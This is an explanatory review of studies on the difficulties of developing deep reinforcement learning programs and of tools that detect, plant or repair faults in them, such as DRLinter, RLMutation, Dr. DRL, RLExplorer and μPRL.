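The survey is also a better guide to what takes effort in a project, while the posts better reflect what people look up. For example, anyone who builds an agent for a new task has to define a reward, so most developers will face that problem at least once, even if they never post about it. The right reward depends on the task and often takes repeated experiments to find, so it is hard for a stranger to settle the question in one reply.

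### A search for challenges on GitHub

Morovati and colleagues recognised that Stack Overflow might mostly attract less experienced developers. To check their taxonomy, they took the 100 DRL projects on GitHub with the most stars from users. They searched the documentation, closed issues and commit messages (notes describing each code change) for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex". Two raters examined a random sample of 254 of the 746 matches and found no challenges of DRL development. The closed issues in the sample mostly came from users who wanted help running the software.

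The researchers conclude that experienced developers generally do not describe their challenges in such places. None of the 254 cases examined was relevant, so the share among all 746 matches is probably below about 1.2%. But the keywords were a poor way to find these challenges, because a developer with a problem is more likely to write that the reward stays at zero than that the task is difficult. Nikanjam and colleagues did find some relevant reports on GitHub when they read the issues themselves.

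The check therefore provides little evidence about what experienced developers struggle with. The main support from outside Stack Overflow is the survey, whose respondents had encountered every challenge and named no others.

### Missing answers and long waits

Morovati and colleagues kept only posts with an accepted answer, which excluded 2,156 posts, or 70% of those they found. Some of the excluded questions had a correct answer that the asker never marked as accepted, but the rest probably include many of the hardest ones. Haj Yahmed and colleagues kept posts without an accepted answer in the deployment study.

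Keeping only questions with accepted answers can distort how common each challenge appears. If developers ask 100 questions about each of two topics, and 40 about the first and 10 about the second get an accepted answer, the first topic will seem four times as common. The filter is unlikely to explain the small number of environment posts, because in the deployment study 76% of environment questions had no accepted answer, close to the 74% for all questions.

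Morovati and colleagues rank parallel processing as the hardest category because its questions had the longest average wait for an accepted answer. The ranking depends on about 12 posts, divided among four challenges. For one of these, multi-processing, the average wait is more than a year. A single late answer can produce an average that long. For example, if three questions waited 1, 2 and 1,100 days, the average would be 368 days but the median would be 2. The researchers warn that the small number of posts may bias this result.

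Hardware can also lengthen the wait for an answer, since few readers have several graphics processors or a computer cluster on which to reproduce a problem. Morovati and colleagues acknowledge that a simple question may go unanswered for a long time because it requires a special configuration. They respond that they also considered the number of posts per category, which some earlier researchers used as a measure of difficulty, and found similar results.

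Among the main categories, parallel processing has the fewest posts but the longest waits. Within DRL issues, comprehension has the most posts, but hyperparameters have the longest average wait. The number of posts reflects how often people ask about a topic, not how hard it is.

On average, 45% of respondents had faced each of the survey's four parallel processing challenges, the lowest figure for any category. Of those who had trouble with graphics processors, 69% rated the effort required as low. Distributed systems, in which a program runs on several computers, were more demanding, and 31% rated the effort as high.

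### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Questions about DRL increased sharply in 2016, peaked in 2019 and 2020, and then declined. Morovati and colleagues suggest that the decline happened because developers had learned more, tutorials had improved and the site already held many answers. They add that research on DRL kept growing, so the decline does not mean that interest had fallen.

Stack Overflow as a whole was also losing questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the yearly total fell from 1.86 million in 2020 to 1.34 million in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, counts 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 969 in September 2026. These figures exclude deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real decline is probably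 steeper.

Many developers now ask AI tools instead. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents said they ask an AI agent for answers, and 64% visit the site less for simple questions. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023 and 79% in 2025. But Poleg warns in *Questions Humans Still Ask* against blaming AI alone, because the decline started earlier and a 2023 moderator strike also disrupted the site.

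The kinds of questions developers ask may also have changed. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says developers report asking more advanced questions on the site and using it to check AI answers. A new study might therefore find fewer questions about basic concepts even if beginners find DRL as confusing as before.

It would also have very little data. The 3,083 posts were about 0.013% of the 23.4 million questions on the site in December 2022. At that rate, a site receiving 969 questions a month would get one about DRL roughly every eight months. Researchers would need another source, but conversations with AI assistants are usually private.

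### Changes in the libraries

In the study, the Gym library attracted the most questions about installation, dependencies (the other software a library needs) and API usage. The Farama Foundation, whose team took over Gym from OpenAI in early 2021, reports that maintenance of the library had stopped by late 2020. The new team worked on it for a while, but it has had no updates since October 2022. *Gym Documentation* now directs users to a replacement called Gymnasium and warns that Gym does not support version 2.0 of NumPy, a basic Python library for numerical work. Users had downloaded Gymnasium more than 18 million times by May 2025, according to the updated text of *Gymnasium* (2024).

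A maintained library still requires changes to old programs. In the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0*, the developers said they intended that version to be the last breaking change for the foreseeable future, but version 1.2.0 dropped support for Python 3.8 and 3.9. That release also moved some older robot simulations to a separate package because they depended on unmaintained software, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium*. Developers who used those simulations had to update their code.

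Keras-RL has fared worse. One developer who asked a question in the study's data called it "under-supported and very poorly documented". Its latest version dates from June 2018, according to Snyk's *keras-rl* page. A version for TensorFlow 2, inarikami's *keras-rl2*, has been read-only since its owner archived it in May 2021.

The survey also suggests that the posts lagged behind practice in 2023. Among respondents, 86% preferred PyTorch and 50% preferred TensorFlow, but 159 posts had the TensorFlow tag and only 65 had the PyTorch tag. The results about particular libraries are therefore the most dated part of the study. Difficulties with concepts, rewards and environments depend much less on software versions.

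### What the researchers recommend

Morovati and colleagues call for better tutorials and a roadmap that introduces DRL concepts in order. Survey respondents complained that many tutorials cover only one domain and contain unnecessary material. The large share of comprehension questions supports this recommendation, although AI assistants may now answer many of them. To address the problems respondents reported, tutorials would need to teach how to design a reward and build an environment, rather than only explain algorithms on ready-made examples.

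The researchers propose a tool that finds and installs DRL libraries suited to a given operating system and Python version, and keeps them compatible during updates. A DRL program often needs a learning library, a deep learning framework and an environment library that work together. The proposal is reasonable, since the deployment study found similar problems. But 78% of the respondents who had faced installation problems rated the effort involved as low, so the tool would probably save experienced developers less time than beginners. The researchers also suggest ready-made packages for parallel training, but they have much less evidence for these.

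The study's last recommendation is for debugging tools that find problems early in development. One such tool could automatically extract the permitted values for a library function's arguments and check a program against them. This could catch some API mistakes, but not a badly chosen reward. Khomh's group has developed several tools for finding and repairing faults in DRL programs.

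## Tools that find, imitate and repair faults (2021–2026)

### DRLinter: checking code without running it

The earliest of these tools is DRLinter, which Nikanjam and colleagues presented in 2021 along with their 11 types of fault. It uses static analysis, examining a program's source code without running it. DRLinter first turns the code into a graph. One node represents the whole program and links to separate nodes for the environment and the DQN. Other nodes represent parts such as the exploration method, the target network and the step that moves the environment forward.

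DRLinter then applies a separate rule for each type of fault it covers. The rule for a missing step, for example, checks whether a step follows the setup of the environment. If none does, DRLinter attaches a fault code to the graph. At the end, it turns all the fault codes into a report. The whole check takes less than two seconds on average.

To test DRLinter, one researcher wrote a working DQN program for CartPole and another planted faults in it, copying patterns from real cases. The tool found the faults in all 15 programs made this way. On six real programs from Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the faults (recall), and 100% of its reports were correct (precision). In the program from post 49035549, it found the unsuitable exploration rate but missed a fault in an activation function, because the graph leaves out the details of the network's layers.

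The researchers had modelled the planted faults on the six real programs, so those programs were not an independent test. They contained so few faults that one more miss would have lowered the recall by more than ten percentage points. All six programs were faulty, so the perfect precision is weak evidence about how often DRLinter would raise false alarms on correct code.

DRLinter also handles only DQN programs written with TensorFlow and Gym, so it can't check programs written with PyTorch, which most respondents to the group's later survey preferred. Nikanjam and colleagues acknowledge that some faults show up only when a program runs.

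### Planting faults to check the tests

In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues examined whether tests of a trained agent would detect a fault. In mutation testing, researchers plant small faults in a working program and run its tests. Tests that miss a planted fault would probably miss a similar real one. For a DRL agent, a test is an environment in which the agent runs, such as CartPole with a heavier pole.

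Their tool, RLMutation, plants 11 kinds of fault, many taken from the group's taxonomy and from Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy of deep learning faults. Some faults corrupt what the agent receives, for example by adding noise to the reward. Others imitate coding mistakes, such as failing to record the end of an episode, and still others change the network's activation function.

Because results depend so heavily on the seed, a low reward does not prove that a test has caught a fault. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents for each combination of task, algorithm and fault. They then compared three rules for deciding whether a test had caught the fault:

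- The ratio rule pairs each faulty agent with a healthy one. It counts the fault as caught if the faulty agent earns less than 90% of the healthy agent's reward in at least 80% of pairs.
- The reward test compares the rewards of the two groups statistically. It requires a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5.
- The distance test measures how much the rewards of healthy and faulty agents differ. It then checks whether this difference exceeds the usual variation among healthy agents.

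The number of faults detected depended on the rule. The researchers planted 12 faults, including two versions of the activation change, in CartPole with PPO, a common algorithm that trains the policy directly. The ratio rule detected 6 of them, the reward test 8 and the distance test 10. Only the distance test detected the fault in which the program failed to record the end of an episode, because the faulty agent fell below the 90% limit in only 5% of pairs.

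A higher count does not prove that the distance test is the best rule, because the test repeatedly draws samples of 10 agents from the same 20, and these overlapping samples can make a chance difference look more certain than it is. Applying the test to two separate groups of healthy agents would show how often this happens.

Tambon and colleagues also created new test environments by changing two physical properties of each task. They used a binary search to find where healthy agents' rewards start to differ from normal. Far beyond that point, healthy agents may fail too, so a test there is of little use for detecting faults. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the reward test missed one activation change in the original environment but detected it in four of eight new ones, mostly those with weaker gravity. A developer who tests an agent only under its training conditions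 could therefore miss a fault that appears under other conditions.

Finally, the researchers planted two faults at once. If *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of environments that catch each fault alone, and *T*<sub>12</sub> is the set that catches the combination, they looked for cases where

|*T*<sub>12</sub>| < |*T*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *T*<sub>2</sub>|.

In such cases, fewer environments catch the combination than catch at least one of its faults alone. This was true of 6 of 12 combinations under the reward test and 16 of 23 under the distance test. The condition is fairly weak, because a combination can meet it and still be as easy to catch as one of its faults. Two combinations met a stricter condition, under which every environment that caught the combination also caught both faults separately.

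### Dr. DRL: forgetting in order to adapt

An agent can also fail when its code is correct, because its environment has changed since training. The usual remedy is to keep training it in the new conditions, but this can be slow, and the agent may lose skills it still needs. Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues (2023), in *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose resetting part of the network first. Their method, Dr. DRL, works as follows:

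1. Before deployment, it records how strongly each neuron in the network responds to observations from training.
2. When a change in the environment pushes the agent's reward below the required level, it selects the least active neurons in each layer. For a layer of *n* neurons and a forget rate of *F* percent, it selects *F*/100 × *n*, rounded to a whole number. With 64 neurons and a forget rate of 10%, that makes 6.
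3. It gives these neurons new random weights, scaled down to be very small.
4. It resumes training in the changed environment.

The size of a neuron's weights affects how fast training changes it, so the reset neurons learn slowly at first while the others adapt quickly. Weights of exactly zero would stop the reset neurons from learning. The method assumes that the most active neurons hold the agent's essential skills and the least active ones hold details of the old environment. Resetting randomly chosen neurons instead would be a good test of this assumption.

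The researchers compared Dr. DRL with ordinary retraining on three simple tasks and three algorithms. In one task, MountainCar, a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. After they increased the gravity from 0.0025 to 0.004 and the car's force from 0.001 to 0.0012, a DQN agent recovered in 236 episodes (436 seconds) with ordinary retraining and 185 episodes (273 seconds) with Dr. DRL.

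Across all nine combinations of task and algorithm, Dr. DRL reduced retraining time by an average of 18.74% and the number of episodes by 17.72%. One combination took 73% less time, and without it the average time saving would be about 12%. Retraining PPO on CartPole took 20.5% longer because its episodes contained more steps.

Dr. DRL also helped agents adapt to more of the changes, raising the success rate from 39% with ordinary retraining to 55%. Both methods succeeded in 35% of cases, only Dr. DRL in another 20%, and only ordinary retraining in 4%. For MountainCar and a third task, Acrobot, an agent counted as recovered if its reward was within 20% of the original target.

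Haj Yahmed and colleagues chose the forget rate and the scale of the new weights separately for each task, from five values of each. The best forget rate was 50% for CartPole and 10% for the other two tasks. A company whose environment has just changed may not have time for this search, and without it the methods would probably help less. Neither method worked in about 41% of cases, and the researchers conclude that some changes still require training a new agent from scratch or redesigning the algorithm.

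### RLExplorer: watching the agent learn

DRLinter cannot detect problems that appear only during training. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced RLExplorer in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*. The tool records data such as rewards, actions and network weights while the program runs. When it detects a symptom of a fault, it displays a warning with possible causes and remedies.

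One check warns if the agent takes the same action more than 10 times within an episode, or repeats a sequence of actions across episodes, because this may mean the agent is stuck. But repetition can also be correct. In MountainCar, a good agent may have to push in one direction for many steps to gain speed.

Another check compares the network's outputs on a fixed set of situations before and after an update. It gives a warning if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, exceeds 0.1. A large change suggests that learning is unstable.

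RLExplorer also checks how quickly exploration declines. It warns if the second derivative of the exploration rate ε, which measures how abruptly its rate of change shifts, is above 0.22. Suppose a program records ε once per episode and halves it each time. The values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give a second difference of

1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25

which triggers the warning. If ε instead halves every five episodes, the figure is only about 0.02, even though exploration has fallen to about 3% by episode 25. This check therefore catches sudden drops but can miss a decline that is still too fast for the task. Users can change the thresholds, which the researchers set through experiments and advice from DRL specialists.

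#### The test on real programs

Bouchoucha and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for programs with known faults that they could reproduce. From 426 posts, they obtained 11 programs containing 12 faults. RLExplorer correctly diagnosed 10 of the 12, including the missing exploration in post 47750291. It missed a wrongly calculated discounted reward and a missing activation function. RLExplorer increased the running time by an average of 16.2%.

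With only 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for RLExplorer's success rate runs from about 55% to 95%. The sample is also narrow, since nine of the 11 programs use CartPole and ten use DQN or a close variant. The only program with a different algorithm contained one of the two faults that RLExplorer missed.

Six of the 11 programs also appear among the real programs that Nikanjam and colleagues collected for DRLinter, and four of those were in DRLinter's direct test. The two tools work differently, but their results come partly from the same few examples. These results show that the tools can find known faults in small DQN programs, but provide little evidence about robots, large games or faults that nobody on Stack Overflow solved.

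RLExplorer also warned of problems that the posts did not mention. The researchers examined these warnings by hand and found them generally relevant to the main fault, but they did not systematically measure the false alarm rate. They also caution that one symptom can have several causes and that new algorithms may need new checks.

#### The user study

The team then asked 15 people with DRL experience, recruited through personal contacts, to debug a DQN program for CartPole that contained five planted faults: poor initial weights, poor initial biases, using the target network to choose actions, failing to update the target network, and reducing exploration too quickly. The researchers marked where the faults were, so participants only had to work out what was wrong.

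Participants worked without RLExplorer for 15 minutes and found an average of 0.87 faults. They then used it on the same program for 10 minutes and found an average of 3.13 more, 3.6 times as many. With RLExplorer, everyone found at least one fault, including the six people who had found none by hand. By the end, 47% of participants had found all five faults.

This order favoured RLExplorer, because participants already knew the program when they started using the tool. The researchers tried to compensate by allowing less time with RLExplorer, but a control group that kept working by hand for the last 10 minutes would have been a better comparison. The five faults were also types that RLExplorer checks for. The difference is large enough that the tool probably helped, but 3.6 likely overstates how much it would help with an unfamiliar fault in a developer's own project.

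### How other groups have used and criticised the work

In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) built on the group's work with a new fault taxonomy and mutation testing tool. They argue that Nikanjam and colleagues concentrated on mistakes in writing an algorithm from scratch, whereas many developers use one from a reliable library. They therefore searched 2,787 posts and other items from GitHub and three question-and-answer sites for faults that could also occur when using such a library.

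They kept five of the original 11 types, renamed one and dropped five. They dropped a type if, for example, it affected only algorithms written from scratch, could occur in any neural network, or came from a post that asked how to do something rather than reporting a fault. The overlap of six types is not fully independent confirmation, because the raters could see the original labels. Their agreement before discussion was also low, at 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

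The new taxonomy has 48 types of fault, including badly designed rewards, which respondents to the 2021 survey had said were missing from the earlier one. Thomas and colleagues derived 15 kinds of planted fault from the new taxonomy and implemented eight in their tool, μPRL.

They compared μPRL with RLMutation by running weak and strong tests. The weak tests started the agent in easy positions, and the strong ones started it where a neural network predicted failure. A useful planted fault should escape weak tests but not strong ones. They measured this as

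sensitivity = (*strong* − *weak*) / *strong*

where *strong* and *weak* are the shares of faulty agents that each set of tests caught. If strong tests catch 75% and weak tests 50%, the sensitivity is 0.33.

| Task and algorithm | RLMutation | μPRL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 0.04 | 0.90 |

RLMutation scored poorly because even the weak tests caught at least 83% of its faults. Tambon and colleagues had already noticed that several of these faults, such as a wrong loss function, were obvious in every test environment. The comparison still somewhat favours μPRL, because Thomas and colleagues removed the most obvious faults from their set and trained the network behind the strong tests on μPRL's faulty agents. Sensitivity can also be high when the tests catch few faulty agents. On Humanoid,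 a difficult robot simulation, μPRL reached 1.00 with one algorithm although the strong tests caught only 17% of the faulty agents.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan a benchmark in which an AI coding agent repairs faulty DRL agents. The coding agent will use various methods for explaining a DRL agent's behaviour, and each method's score will depend on how well the repaired agent performs. The planned faults draw on the 2021 taxonomy and on RLMutation. They also include failures with no mistake in the code, such as when a cooling system trained on summer weather is used in winter.

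In one planned fault, the discount factor γ is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away then has a present value of 10 × 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.02, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away has a value of 0.3. The agent will collect the small treasure and ignore the large one. The benchmark has no results yet.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, applied RLMutation's approach to the connection between an environment and the program that trains the agent, which may run on different machines. They planted faults such as delayed observations and rounded rewards in four simulated control tasks. When a fault affected only some values, checking for a minimum improvement in reward caught at most 10% of the faulty runs, and comparing them with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%.

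Most of the faults that escaped did little harm to the final policy. In 723 of the 728 runs with these faults, the agents scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average. But the faults could still make the training records wrong. When the researchers replaced every reward with zero in Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum, the log showed the best possible score of 0, although the agents' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. Gou and Lu also found a real fault of this kind in version 1.3 of Gymnasium. In one mode, its statistics left out the first reward of most episodes.

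Their solution keeps a record on each side of the connection and compares the two at every step. It caught the planted fault in all 585 runs where they tried it, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time. The perfect result follows from the method, since they define these faults as differences between the two records. The method would miss a badly designed reward, because both sides would record the same number.
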